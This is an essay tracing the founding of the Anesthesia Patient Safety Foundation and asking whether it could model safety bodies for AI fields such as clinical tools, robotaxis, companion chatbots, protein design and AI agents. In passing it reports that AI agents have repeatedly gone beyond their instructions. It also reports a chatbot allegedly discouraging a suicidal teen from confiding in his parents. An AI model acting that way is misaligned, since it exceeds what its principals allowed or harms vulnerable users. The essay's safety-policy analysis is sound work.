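# The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation as a Model for a Safety Body in One Field of AI

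## How anesthesiologists came to found a safety foundation

The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) is an American nonprofit whose stated aim is "that no patient shall be harmed by anesthesia." It publishes a newsletter, awards research grants and holds workshops on particular dangers. A small group of anesthesiologists and an engineer thought of it in October 1984 and incorporated it a year later. In *The APSF at 25*, Eichhorn (2010) calls it the first patient safety organization and credits it with starting a movement that later spread through medicine. Eichhorn was the founding editor of its newsletter, and most other accounts of the founding also come from people who helped build the foundation. The accounts agree on the main events but differ on some dates.

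When an AI system does harm, someone has to investigate, and someone has to write a rule to prevent a repeat. The people who build one kind of system, such as clinical tools or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in software or on the web), could set up their own body to lead that work, as anesthesiologists are often thought to have done.

### How anesthesia killed people

An anesthesiologist is a physician who keeps a patient unconscious, free of pain and alive during an operation. Much of the danger involves the patient's breathing. The anesthesiologist often gives a drug that paralyzes the muscles so that the surgeon can work, but it also paralyzes the muscles used for breathing. So the anesthesiologist slides a tube through the mouth into the windpipe and connects it by hoses to a machine that supplies oxygen and anesthetic gas. The patient then depends on this connection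 to breathe, and a few minutes without oxygen can cause permanent brain damage.

Around 1980, the breathing line failed in a few familiar ways. One was that the tube could go into the gullet, which opens just behind the windpipe, without anyone noticing. The machine then pumps gas into the stomach, while the anesthetized patient lies still instead of choking and struggling. Ellison C. Pierce Jr., the Boston anesthesiologist who led the creation of the foundation, explained in *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology* (1986) why people took so long to notice. A patient with plenty of oxygen already in the lungs can go several minutes before the level in the blood drops far enough for a pulse oximeter (a sensor that measures it continuously) to register the fall. A capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in exhaled breath, shows the mistake within one breath. But even in 1986 the pulse oximeter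 was new to the market, and specialists still disagreed about what to monitor routinely.

A hose could also come loose, and the ventilator would keep pumping into the room. The machine had separate controls for oxygen and for nitrous oxide, the anesthetic known as laughing gas, so someone who meant to shut off the nitrous oxide at the end of an operation could shut off the oxygen instead. Manufacturers later added mechanisms that stop an anesthetist from cutting the oxygen by accident, which Stoelting's *APSF History* dates to the 1980s.

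Nobody knew how many patients died from anesthesia in the United States because, as Pierce admitted, the country had no satisfactory system for reporting deaths and injuries. He could offer only informed guesses. He put the number of anesthetics at about 20 million a year and reported a common belief that one patient in every 4,000 to 10,000 died as a direct result, or 2,000 to 5,000 deaths a year. Perhaps as many again survived with injuries such as permanent brain damage. Keenan and Boyan, whose review he cited, had counted cases at a single hospital. They found 1.7 cardiac arrests due to anesthesia per 10,000 anesthetics, about half of them fatal, and could name a specific error in 75 percent of the arrests. Pierce added that an unknown share of deaths under anesthesia came from the patient's disease or an unpredictable reaction, and that anesthetists should not be blamed for those.

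### From a lecture to a foundation

Pierce had been collecting such cases for more than twenty years. When he began his training in 1954, monitoring meant counting heartbeats and breaths, looking at the pupils and taking an occasional blood pressure, according to APSF's *Pierce, Siker Deliver Keynote ASA Lectures* (1995). If a patient died on the table, the family heard only that he or she could not tolerate the anesthesia (Eichhorn and Cooper, *A Tribute to Ellison C. (Jeep) Pierce, Jr., MD*, 2011). In 1962 Leroy Vandam, Pierce's chief at the Peter Bent Brigham Hospital in Boston, assigned him a lecture for trainees on "anesthesia accidents." Pierce based it on mishaps he knew about personally, kept the notes, and went on adding files and clippings. One case was that of a friend's 18-year-old daughter, who died during dental surgery after a breathing tube went into her gullet and no one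 recognized it in time.

By the 1970s Pierce was chairman of anesthesia at another Boston hospital, the New England Deaconess. His department was one of four that took part in studies of errors and equipment failures led by Jeffrey Cooper, a bioengineer in the anesthesia department of the Massachusetts General Hospital. Cooper thought being an outsider to anesthesia was an advantage. Cooper (2007) describes himself in *The APSF* as an engineer whose eye "had not been trained to accept the normalcy" of how anesthetists worked. Richard Kitz, the chairman of Cooper's department, presented the findings to audiences abroad.

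The public heard about the problem on April 22, 1982, when the ABC television program *20/20* showed a segment called "The Deep Sleep: 6,000 Will Die or Suffer Brain Damage." Pierce (2007) describes it in *Looking Back*. The announcer told viewers that general anesthesia was safe most of the time, but that "you should not do it, if you can avoid it in any way." The program showed patients whom anesthetists had injured, including one in a coma because an anesthesiologist had turned off the oxygen instead of the nitrous oxide. A spokesperson described a New York hospital where two anesthesia staff covered five operating rooms and, when asked how, answered that "they run quickly and pray a lot." The program's figure of 6,000 was in line with what the specialty itself believed. Pierce's own estimate of deaths and severe injuries runs from about 4,000 to 10,000 a year.

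Cooper recalls that many patients who came for surgery the next day asked whether the anesthetist would use an oxygen analyzer, a device that checks the oxygen in the gas the patient breathes. He thinks the true answer for most of them was no.

Pierce was then first vice president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), and so in line to lead it. Malpractice costs were also rising, and he believed safer anesthesia would remedy both problems. He pressed for a new ASA Committee on Patient Safety and Risk Management. The society already had a peer review committee, but by his account it had never before addressed patient safety so specifically. One of the new committee's first projects was a series of safety videotapes, with Pierce as executive producer. The committee's exact starting date is uncertain. Pierce places the decision to create it in the months around the broadcast, Eichhorn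 places it as Pierce's presidency approached in October 1983, and Stoelting places it during the presidency. In all three accounts, the committee came before the foundation.

Kitz gave a lecture at the Royal College of Anaesthetists in England about human error and preventable mishaps, using Cooper's material. Cecil Gray, a senior British professor in the audience, suggested an international meeting on the subject. Kitz took the idea home to Cooper and to Pierce, who was by then ASA president. The three men hosted the International Symposium on Preventable Anesthesia Mortality and Morbidity in Boston in October 1984, right after the ASA's annual meeting. About 50 people attended by invitation, from the United States, Britain, Australia, South Africa and Belgium. They agreed on little, and Pierce remembered loud debate, especially over monitoring equipment. He thought they agreed most on how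 to define outcome, morbidity and mortality.

After the closing session, Pierce laid out a plan to the few people who had stayed behind for an independent foundation devoted only to making anesthesia safer, and they agreed at once. When he asked what to call it, Cooper proposed that the name describe the foundation.

The group could have worked through the ASA's new committee, and it briefly considered attaching a safety society to an international body such as the World Health Organization. It dropped the international option because the Boston debates had given it reason to expect that quarrels among countries would block any action. Pierce wanted a small group that no large organization, including the ASA, directly controlled. Eichhorn explains that such a group could act without a slow approval process, talk openly about accidents, which were a politically sensitive subject, and bring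 in people whom a physicians' society would not normally seat, including nurse anesthetists, equipment makers, insurers and regulators. In *Historical Perspective of APSF Shows Safety Advocacy* (1996), E.S. Siker, a past president of the ASA who became the foundation's first secretary, similarly wrote that the foundation could promote safety in ways that would be difficult within an ASA committee.

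The organizers met in July 1985 and set four goals: to sponsor investigations into preventable anesthetic injuries, to encourage programs that would reduce them, to spread information about their causes, and to send a free newsletter to everyone who gives anesthesia. That October, with starting money from the ASA and industry in hand, more than 30 prospective officers and directors met at the ASA's annual meeting and accepted articles of incorporation dated October 2, 1985. Pierce became president. The first newsletter went to 45,000 recipients in March 1986. Its lead story announced the foundation, and other articles discussed whether there was such a thing as minimal monitoring and described a British inquiry into deaths around surgery.

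The founders also asked Arthur Keats, an anesthesiologist who questioned whether credible research on safety was possible, to set up the review of grant applications. Cooper says they wanted him because of his doubts, "to be sure we didn't fool ourselves."

### The date and the purpose

The group conceived the foundation in 1984, but it came into legal existence in the autumn of 1985, the date that Eichhorn (2025) also gives in *The Anesthesia Patient Foundation at 40 Years*. A minor two-day discrepancy remains over the day of incorporation, which *Safety Foundation Organized* (Cooper and Pierce, 1986), the lead article of the first newsletter, gives as September 30. Many accounts place the founding in 1984. For instance, an ASA column on the medical site KevinMD (2015) says Pierce became the foundation's president that year. A likely source of the error is Siker's history, which says that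 Pierce "inaugurated" the foundation at the 1984 ASA meeting. Siker also puts the Boston symposium in 1983, with 40 participants. Pierce and Cooper both date it to 1984 and count about 50, and their accounts are better evidence because they ran the symposium.

Although the foundation grew out of a concern with accidents, its founders did not set it up to review accidents that anesthesiologists sent in. The founding documents mention fostering "investigations," but the word there means research. Cooper and Pierce named two tasks for the first year, a newsletter and a research fund, and the first four grants went to studies of outcomes, surgical risk, alarms on anesthesia machines, and how anesthesiologists solve problems in a simulator. Pierce did want accident reporting. In his 1986 article he called for mandatory systems at the hospital, regional and national levels, and he looked to state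 and local governments to set up the statistical part, but he did not propose that the foundation run the systems. In 2010, Eichhorn listed an incident-reporting network among the ideas that the foundation had debated throughout its history and never resolved.

Warner and Warner (2021), in *The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America*, trace the foundation, the ASA's committees on safety and on standards of care, and its Closed Claims Project (a study of finished malpractice cases) to one small team around Pierce. They argue that these efforts were coordinated because they shared leaders. This overlap also makes it easy to credit the foundation with work that the ASA did.

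### The argument for copying it

Within medicine, the argument for copying anesthesiology's approach to safety dates back to at least 2000. David Gaba, the Stanford anesthesiologist who held the early simulator grant, made it in *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care* (2000), and pointed to an "inside out" approach in which the practitioners were also the researchers. The same year, Stoelting (2000), by then the foundation's president, offered its lessons to the rest of health care.

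No one appears to have proposed the foundation as a model for AI in print. Writers on AI governance have drawn on other models. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, come closest. They want hospitals to review failures of clinical AI as surgeons review deaths and complications, case by case and without blame. They warn that AI tools change version, often belong to outside vendors and can fail in ways that are hard to reproduce. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) draws on clinical research and civil aviation. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds finance and pharmaceuticals, and uses aviation to argue that operators, regulators and investigators should be separate institutions. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would license AI engineers and make them responsible for policing themselves. This resembles anesthesiology's self-government but relies on compulsory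 licenses rather than a voluntary foundation.

The argument for copying the foundation is therefore a reconstruction. It has six premises:

1. The field owns a recurring harm: its members cause it, can prevent it, are blamed for it and bear part of its cost.
2. A body that the field sets up can speak candidly about the harm.
3. Incidents reach reviewers who learn from them.
4. The lessons become standards that people follow.
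5. Harm falls as a result.
6. An AI field, meaning a group of developers or researchers who build one kind of AI system, resembles the specialty in these respects.

The first five premises are claims about anesthesia, and they can be true of the specialty without being true of the foundation. The founders gave candor as their reason for making the foundation independent. But the foundation did not take in cases for review, and when its directors discussed monitoring standards in December 1985, they reached no decision. They eventually agreed that it would not present itself as a formal standards-setting organization and would limit itself to education and advocacy. Premises 3 and 4 may still hold if other bodies reviewed cases and wrote the standards. But an AI field that copied only the foundation would get a newsletter and a research fund, and would need other bodies for that work.

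## What it means for a field to own a harm

Under premise 1, a field owns a harm when it causes the harm, can prevent it, takes the blame and bears part of the cost. In many accidents, these fall to different people. In 1940, for example, two patients died because repainted carbon dioxide cylinders were used in place of oxygen cylinders. An anesthetist gave the gas, but equipment makers had the better remedy. In 1954 they introduced pin indexing, which fits each machine connection with pins that match only the right cylinder.

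People can also be blamed for harm they did not cause. Pierce quoted a textbook chapter by Tinker and Roberts, who complained that lawyers had profited from the idea that any death under anesthesia must be due to a physician's error. They attributed the idea partly to anesthesiologists' habit of blaming themselves. Pierce added that the attention his specialty paid to its mishaps had probably increased the number of lawsuits.

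In anesthesia the four mostly coincided, at least for the specialty as a whole. A single anesthetist or hospital rarely saw a disaster, and Pierce thought this was why hospital staff and administrators lost interest in the problem. But insurers set premiums by specialty, so careful anesthesiologists also paid for other people's accidents. Anesthesia accounted for 3 or 4 percent of malpractice claims but more than 10 percent of the money paid. The specialty therefore had a reason to act together, even though few of its members had one individually.

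### Cooper's interviews

The best evidence that anesthetists caused much of the harm, and could prevent it, came from Cooper's studies of errors. The studies began with a chance conversation in 1974 that led to an invitation for Cooper to lecture on human factors. He called the talk "The anaesthesia machine: an accident waiting to happen." Someone in the audience suggested that he try the critical incident technique, which John Flanagan had pioneered during the Second World War. In this technique, the investigator asks practitioners to describe particular events that went badly or nearly did, then looks for patterns across them.

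Cooper and three colleagues published their first results in *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (1978). They interviewed 47 staff and resident anesthesiologists at one urban teaching hospital. They kept an event only if it could have had a bad outcome and either the anesthetist had clearly departed from accepted practice or equipment had malfunctioned. They left out any event they doubted was preventable. This gave them 359 incidents, which they coded under 23 headings and searched for trends by computer.

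Human error played a part in 82 percent of the incidents and outright equipment failure in 14 percent, and 16 incidents fit neither group. The most frequent incident was a disconnected breathing circuit, followed by an accidental change in gas flow and a mix-up of syringes. The ten most common also included a breathing tube removed too early and a patient whose blood volume had fallen too low. The incidents ranged in severity from a faulty laryngoscope (the instrument used to see the windpipe) to a disconnection that killed the patient.

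Those percentages separate people from machines too cleanly, because Cooper's team found that equipment design had contributed to many of the human errors, along with inexperience, haste, distraction and poor communication. An anesthetist who turned the wrong knob made an error that someone else had made more likely by putting two similar knobs side by side. Local practice also mattered. In preliminary results from a second hospital, changing anesthetists mid-case started as many incidents as it uncovered, and the researchers concluded that relief might help only if the departing anesthetist handed over information and authority carefully.

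*An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management* (Cooper, Newbower and Kitz, 1984) extended the interviews to 139 anesthesiologists, residents and nurse anesthetists, who described more than 1,000 incidents. Earlier research had mostly counted deaths, but Cooper's team studied how errors happened, whatever the outcome. *Looking back on the anesthesia critical incident studies* (Pierce, 2002) called the work "the first useful mirror for clinicians to reflect on their practice." *The impact of "To Err Is Human" on patient safety in anesthesiology* (Neuhaus, Grawe and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,036 anesthesia publications from 2000 to 2019 that cited *To Err Is Human*, an American report on medical error, and found that Cooper's 1984 paper was the most or second most cited work throughout that period.

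The studies made deaths look preventable because the common incidents were ordinary. An alarm can detect a loose hose, and a label can prevent a syringe swap. Many of the incidents had done no harm, which also showed that someone could catch the problem in time. But Cooper's team had collected only preventable incidents, so the 82 percent they attributed to error is a share of those incidents, not of anesthetic deaths. They also pointed out that each interview yielded an unknown fraction of what the person had seen, so they could compare how common different incidents were but not estimate how often any of them happened.

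### Keats's objection

Anesthetists already disagreed about how many deaths came from error. In 1949 Robert Macintosh, who held the chair of anesthesia at Oxford, argued that nobody should die of an anesthetic and that most such deaths were the anesthetist's fault. Keats attacked that view in *What Do We Know about Anesthetic Mortality?* (1979). He first gave the paper as a lecture in March 1978, some months before Cooper's study appeared, so he was not responding to Cooper.

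Keats accepted that some anesthetic deaths came from error, but suggested that the proportion might be about 10 percent. He argued that many of the drugs and techniques were hazardous in themselves. One of his examples was malignant hyperthermia, a runaway overheating that certain anesthetic drugs trigger in a small number of susceptible people. An anesthetist could do everything correctly and still lose such a patient. Keats was equally unwilling to blame the drugs without proof of cause and effect, and the specialty had reason to be cautious about this. In 1954 Beecher and Todd had reviewed about 600,000 anesthetics and concluded that muscle relaxants, above all curare, were inherently toxic. It later became clear that patients could die of breathing failure if the anesthetist did not reverse the curare at the end of surgery.

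William Hamilton, a friend of Keats, replied in an editorial the same year. He accepted many of the points but thought error accounted for closer to 90 percent of the deaths. Neither man had the data to settle the question. Keenan and Boyan's study of one hospital, which identified a specific error in three quarters of its cardiac arrests, is closer to Hamilton's view. But they counted only arrests they judged to be due solely to anesthesia, which excluded the mixed cases where Keats's doubts are strongest.

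Malignant hyperthermia also supplies the better reply to Keats. In 1975 the South African anesthetist Gai Harrison reported that the drug dantrolene was a specific antidote, and deaths from the condition fell from 80 percent of cases to almost none. Nobody had been at fault for the earlier deaths, yet the field learned to prevent them. Keats was right that a bad outcome does not prove a mistake. But to own a harm, a field only needs to be able to find a way to prevent it, and a field that looks only for mistakes will miss remedies like dantrolene.

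### A death three days after surgery

A case is harder when nobody can say whether anesthesia was the cause. Suppose a frail 84-year-old woman with narrowed coronary arteries has surgery for a broken hip. Her blood pressure drops during the operation, and several minutes pass before the anesthesiologist notices and corrects it. She wakes up normally, but on the third day she has a heart attack and dies.

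The anesthetic may have contributed. Pierce noted in 1986 that both high and low blood pressure during surgery are associated with heart attacks in patients with coronary disease, and he thought automatic cuffs, which measure pressure more often, might well reduce them. But her arteries, the fracture and the surgery contributed too. In work that APSF's *From the Literature* summarized for anesthetists, Gaba and two colleagues described how simple incidents can begin with the patient's disease, the surgery or the anesthetist, and how they readily combine into something dangerous in a paralyzed patient on a ventilator. Her family will probably blame age and bad luck, and no insurer is likely to pay.

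Whether her death counts as an anesthetic death depends on the study. Researchers have used cutoffs ranging from a few hours after the anesthetic to thirty days or more, so some studies would include her and others would not. The count also depends on how large a part anesthesia must have played. A 1982 British survey attributed about 280 deaths a year directly to anesthesia and found a further 1,800, more than six times as many, in which anesthesia was thought to have played some part, according to NZPA's *Most U.K. deaths under anaesthetic 'avoidable'*, a news agency story of the time.

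A later British inquiry covered every death within 30 days of an operation in three regions. *From the Literature* (Buck, Devlin and Lunn, 1988) summarized its findings for the foundation's readers. In an answer printed in UK Parliament's *NHS patients statistics*, the health minister Edwina Currie said that 0.7 percent of patients died after about half a million operations. Most were elderly and died of their illness or of another disease. Reviewers attributed a death solely to avoidable surgical or anesthetic factors in only one operation in 25,000, or about 20 of the 3,500 deaths.

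The same difficulty appears in the Virginia hospital that Keenan and Boyan studied. According to *From the Literature* (Keenan, Boyan and Eichhorn, 1986), 20 of the 27 arrests happened to patients in the sicker groups on the ASA's scale of physical health. The healthier groups had seven arrests and two deaths in more than 163,000 anesthetics. The public found these few deaths among healthy patients the hardest to accept, and blame for them was the easiest to assign.

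Anesthesia fully owned a fairly small set of harms, such as those caused by a loose hose or a breathing tube placed in the esophagus. Surgery and disease contributed to a much larger set that anesthesia only partly owned. The small set was enough to organize around because everyone agreed on what had gone wrong. An AI field that wanted to copy the foundation would need a similar set of harms.

### Clinical AI tools

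Hospitals and clinics now use AI to read scans, draft notes, suggest prescriptions and sort patients by urgency. In August 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that 60 of the AI-enabled medical devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had been recalled a total of 182 times, with about 43 percent of the recalls coming within a year of authorization. A recall is evidence of a defect but not necessarily of an injury. In February 2026 Reuters reported on injuries involving a navigation system for sinus surgery whose maker had added AI. After the change, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were hurt. Two patients who had strokes sued. The reports do not establish that the AI was responsible, and the company that now owns the device denied any link.

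Anyone investigating a case like this must work out whether the surgeon, the software or the patient's anatomy was to blame. Mui and colleagues designed their review process for this problem. They ask reviewers to trace the case from the patient's information through the AI's output and the clinician's reading of it to what happened next, and to mark each place where risk entered, rather than choose between blaming the clinician and blaming the tool.

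The process starts when someone notices an error or a near miss. A clinician then fills in a short form recording the tool, its input and output, what a safe answer would have been, and the actual or potential harm. Staff preserve the evidence, including the software version and any logs. A group with clinical, technical and safety expertise reviews the case and assigns a corrective action to a named owner with a deadline. If the logs are missing, the group reviews the case anyway and treats the gap as a weakness that the hospital should fix.

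Mui and colleagues classify each case by what set it off, how the tool or workflow produced the risk, how care suffered, and what the hospital will change. One example involves methotrexate, which many patients take once a week and which can be lethal if taken daily. The patient's medication history was incomplete, and a pill bottle from elsewhere listed a daily dose. The AI accepted that dose and recommended a refill. The group suggests a fixed software rule that checks dosing frequency and a pharmacist's review of risky refills.

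Two clinicians classified five such cases and agreed on all 20 judgments. This is weak evidence, because the cases were illustrations rather than reports from a working hospital, and the raters' initials match those of Mui and Basu, two of the paper's four authors. The proposal also leaves out patients who consult a consumer chatbot on their own, although ECRI, a nonprofit that tests medical equipment, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026.

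Clinical AI therefore has a recurring harm, but hospitals and vendors deal with different parts of it. Hospitals see the cases, and patients can sue them and their doctors. Vendors can change the model and are often the only ones who know which version was running. The existing body, the Coalition for Health AI, has members from both groups. In September 2025 it joined the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, in issuing guidance that asks hospitals to report AI safety events voluntarily and confidentially. The coalition is closer to the founders' mixed board of doctors, manufacturers and insurers than anything else in AI, but it covers every use of AI in medicine, whereas the anesthesiologists had one kind of accident to discuss.

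### Automated driving

A company that runs driverless taxis is closest to the anesthesiologist's position. It builds the driving software, usually owns the cars, decides where they go and can stop them all. When a car hits someone, there is no human driver to share the blame.

Driverless cars cause harm, but less than the human drivers they replace. In a 2025 paper, researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas and found 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse. Waymo had an interest in the result, although the underlying crash reports go to the federal government. Some failures recur. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times in the autumn of 2025 when Waymo cars illegally passed its stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles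 that December. None of the Austin cases injured a child. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and federal regulators opened an investigation.

Even here the cause can be shared. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise did not cause the first collision, but its software caused the dragging, and the company then failed to tell regulators about it plainly. California suspended its permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Cruise, which could have prevented the dragging, bore the consequences of both the incident and its lack of candor.

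With driver assistance, where a human must stay alert, ownership of a harm is again divided. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a 2019 crash and the driver the rest. The car, on Autopilot, had run through an intersection and killed a young woman while the driver was reaching for his phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

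Automated driving already has its own safety body. Ford, General Motors and Toyota formed the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium in 2019 with SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards. The consortium publishes best practices, such as how to select and train the people who sit behind the wheel during tests. Federal agencies collect crash reports and investigate. Anesthesia divided the work in a similar way, though its investigators lacked the legal powers these agencies have.

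### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are built to hold long personal conversations, often in the voice of a friend or partner, and people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way. The gravest harm families have alleged is suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs a popular companion service, in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI, and seven more suits against the company followed in November. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in several states.

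The lawsuits establish who takes the blame, but not how often a chatbot is the cause. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, then more than a million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Many of them would have been in that state without a chatbot, and a chatbot may have helped some of them. In the Raine case, OpenAI defended itself with the argument that Keats made for anesthetists. It said that Raine had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. His parents answer that the chatbot had also discouraged him from confiding in them.

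A death like his resembles that of the frail woman with the broken hip, since the person was already at risk and the product may have made things worse. But the companies can prevent some of the exposure. Character.AI, for example, ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. The companies also have every message on record, which is better evidence than a surgical team usually has. A California law in force since January 2026 has made the cost more certain. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets injured people sue.

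The makers of these products do not appear to have a safety body of their own. They meet three of the four conditions and partly meet the fourth, causing the harm, yet the pressure on them has come from parents, courts and legislators. Anesthesiologists were in a similar position in the early 1980s after the television broadcast, but their professional society had a president who had spent twenty years collecting cases.

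### Protein design and AI agents

Scientists who use AI to design new proteins are in almost the opposite position, with shared rules but no recurring harm. In March 2024 more than 100 of them published commitments that include assessing the risks of their tools and buying synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The fear is that someone could use the same methods to make a toxin or a part of a virus.

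The best evidence of a weakness came from a test that Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI tools to redesign known toxins on a computer, and some of the software used by DNA suppliers failed to recognize the altered versions. They never made the proteins. After they worked with the suppliers on a repair, the software still missed about 3 percent of the designs most likely to work. The episode resembles a near miss, and the researchers reported it and worked on a fix, as Cooper would have wanted. But no patients, lawsuits or insurance bills push the field to continue this work, and if an attack ever came, the culprit would probably be someone who hadn't signed any agreement.

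Developers of AI agents fall between these cases. Their agents have repeatedly gone beyond instructions, and the developers can change how an agent behaves and restrict what it may do. But the business that deploys the agent also sets its permissions, and the user gives it the task. The person harmed may be a stranger whose account or website the agent has entered. Developers take most of the public blame, but courts have so far done little to settle who pays.

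### A licensed person in the room

An anesthesiologist was licensed and stayed with one patient from start to finish. When a manufacturer's bad design or a surgeon's haste endangered the patient, the anesthesiologist was watching and could often correct the problem within minutes. If they didn't, their name was on the chart, they could lose their license, and their insurer could have to pay. This is why Cooper could learn so much by interviewing 47 people in one hospital, each of whom had been present and could say what they had done.

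No such person exists for most AI systems. The developer trains the model months before the harm, a hospital or other business deploys it, and the user acts on its output. A clinician who approves a refill is licensed and present, but cannot see why the AI suggested it. The developer's engineers may never learn of the harm. Interviews like Cooper's would have to cover all three parties, two of which might be in litigation with each other.

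A developer can change a model for every user in a day, whereas the foundation had to persuade tens of thousands of practitioners gradually, through its newsletter. Several AI fields therefore meet the condition of being able to prevent the harm more fully than anesthesia did. But the group that can make the change is less closely connected to the group that sees the injury and pays for it. Robotaxi companies fill both roles because they operate their own cars.

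| Field | Do members cause a recurring harm? | Can members prevent it? | Who takes the blame? | Who bears the cost? | Body the field has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anesthesia, about 1985 | Yes for breathing accidents; shared in frail patients | Yes, with monitoring and better equipment | The anesthetist | Patients; anesthetists through premiums; hospitals | The foundation and the ASA |
| Clinical AI tools | Probably; the share due to AI is often unclear | Split between vendor and hospital | Clinicians, hospitals and vendors | Patients; liability still unsettled | Coalition for Health AI |
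| Automated driving | Yes, at a lower rate than human drivers | Yes, where the company runs the cars | The company; shared with the driver in driver assistance | Crash victims; the company | Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium |
| Companion chatbots | Alleged in lawsuits; cause disputed | In part, through design and age limits | The company | Users and families; companies through settlements | None apparent |
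| Protein design | None known; weaknesses found in tests | In part, with DNA suppliers | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | The 2024 commitments, with no enforcement |
| AI agents | Yes | Split between developer and deployer | Mostly the developer | Unsettled | A standards body that frontier developers plan |

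## Who ran and paid for the foundation

The anesthesia accidents of 1985 were plainly the responsibility of anesthesiologists, but that can also be a reason to keep quiet. Premise 2 is that a body the field sets up can speak candidly about the harm. The founders hoped independence would make that candor possible, and they might need it from three parties. The ASA might want to spare its members embarrassment. Equipment makers might want to play down faults in their products, or to sell more of them. A government agency might penalize people for what they admitted. The foundation was largely independent of government and partly independent of the ASA, but it depended on equipment makers from the beginning.

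### The first money and the first board

The ASA gave $100,000 to start the foundation. Matching gifts came from Ohmeda, which made anesthesia machines, and the Parker B. Francis Foundation, a charity that had grown out of the ventilator maker Puritan Bennett.

A committee of seven ran the foundation. Four members were Pierce, Siker, Cooper and Joachim Gravenstein, an anesthesiologist at the University of Florida. The other three came from business. Dekle Rountree, the head of Ohmeda, became vice president, and Burton Dole, the head of Puritan Bennett, became treasurer, so two of the four officers came from the companies linked to the matching gifts. James Holzer came from the Risk Management Foundation, which insured Harvard's doctors and hospitals against malpractice claims. Eichhorn calls him its chief executive, but the foundation's own 1986 list describes him as a vice president.

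Accounts differ on the size of the full board. Eichhorn, who worked from the executive committee's minutes, says it had 30 members, half appointed by the ASA and half by the foundation. Cooper remembers 40, including three nurse anesthetists. The list of directors that APSF printed in March 1986 supports the smaller figure. It has 29 names, and Eichhorn mentions that one seat was still open a few months earlier. Cooper may be remembering a later board.

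Judging by their printed affiliations, 15 of the 29 were anesthesiologists at hospitals and universities, six worked for equipment or drug companies, and three worked for malpractice insurers. The other five were a lawyer, a nurse anesthetist, a planner from the American Hospital Association, an official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Cooper.

### Ties to the ASA and to government

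The founders decided against an international parent such as the World Health Organization and kept the foundation outside the ASA's direct control, but it remained tied to the ASA. Siker recalls that the ASA's House of Delegates approved the plan, and describes the foundation as a way for the ASA to expand its role in safety. The ASA's office did part of the bookkeeping. ProPublica's *Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation* shows that as late as 2013, the foundation's tax return labeled its directors as elected either by the ASA or by the foundation. The 2024 return lists a chief executive and a chief financial officer whose entire pay came from a related organization, presumably the ASA.

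This closeness did not stop the foundation from raising subjects that embarrassed anesthesiologists. For years its newsletter carried arguments about anesthetists who read during operations. In 2005 Cooper organized a workshop at which a survivor and the relatives of other patients described what anesthesia accidents had done to them. The foundation had more trouble when individual colleagues were the danger. It wanted to propose ways of dealing with aging or impaired anesthetists, but Eichhorn lists this among the projects that achieved little.

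The foundation's response to *To Err Is Human* is harder to interpret. The report praised the foundation, but the foundation objected to the report's emphasis on finding and punishing bad practitioners and argued for fixing the systems in which practitioners worked. Cooper's interviews gave good grounds for that view, since badly designed equipment had contributed to so many errors, but it was also the view that best suited the ASA's members.

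Anesthesiologists and nurse anesthetists both give anesthesia in the United States, and they have long disputed how much supervision the nurses need. Cooper says the founders put the politics aside to bring nurses onto the board. In 2019, the foundation and the American Association of Nurse Anesthetists fell out over the publication of a summary of the World Health Organization's anesthesia standards, according to Anesthesiology News' *Dispute Over the Distribution of the WHO Anesthesia Safety Standards* (2019). Nurse anesthetists still sat on the board in 2024.

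Government had less influence. APSF's *Safety Foundation Needs Members* (1987) states that the foundation's only support was memberships and contributions from individuals, companies and foundations. One FDA official was a director and two more sat on committees, all three from the center that regulates medical devices. The FDA and the foundation also held joint meetings, including a workshop on human error around 1990. The directors could therefore talk to a regulator regularly without taking orders from one, but they had no legal power to demand hospital records or make anyone follow their advice.

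### The newsletter

The founders made the newsletter their first priority and sent it free so that cost would not keep anyone from reading it. Within a year the mailing had grown from 45,000 copies to more than 50,000, but only about 3,000 people had paid $25 to become members.

Puritan Bennett's staff typeset, printed and mailed the APSF newsletter, and Hewlett-Packard gave the editor a computer for word processing. Ten years later the same company's staff were still producing it, though the company had become Nellcor Puritan Bennett and the print run had passed 60,000 (APSF, *Nellcor Puritan Bennett and Hewlett-Packard Thanked*, 1996). The newsletter now comes out three times a year in eight languages (Warner and Cole, *APSF 2000–2025*, 2025; newsletter masthead).

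Its most useful work was probably spreading news of hazards that few readers would have met themselves. In 1991, for instance, it published the first report of what people came to call Monday morning carbon monoxide poisoning. An anesthesia machine recycles the patient's breath through a chemical that absorbs carbon dioxide. If the chemical dried out completely, as it could over a weekend, some anesthetic gases reacted with it to form carbon monoxide, and the first patient of the day breathed it in. An anesthetist who saw one such case would have had little chance of guessing the cause. The report became national news, and the foundation later held a conference on how to prevent the reaction.

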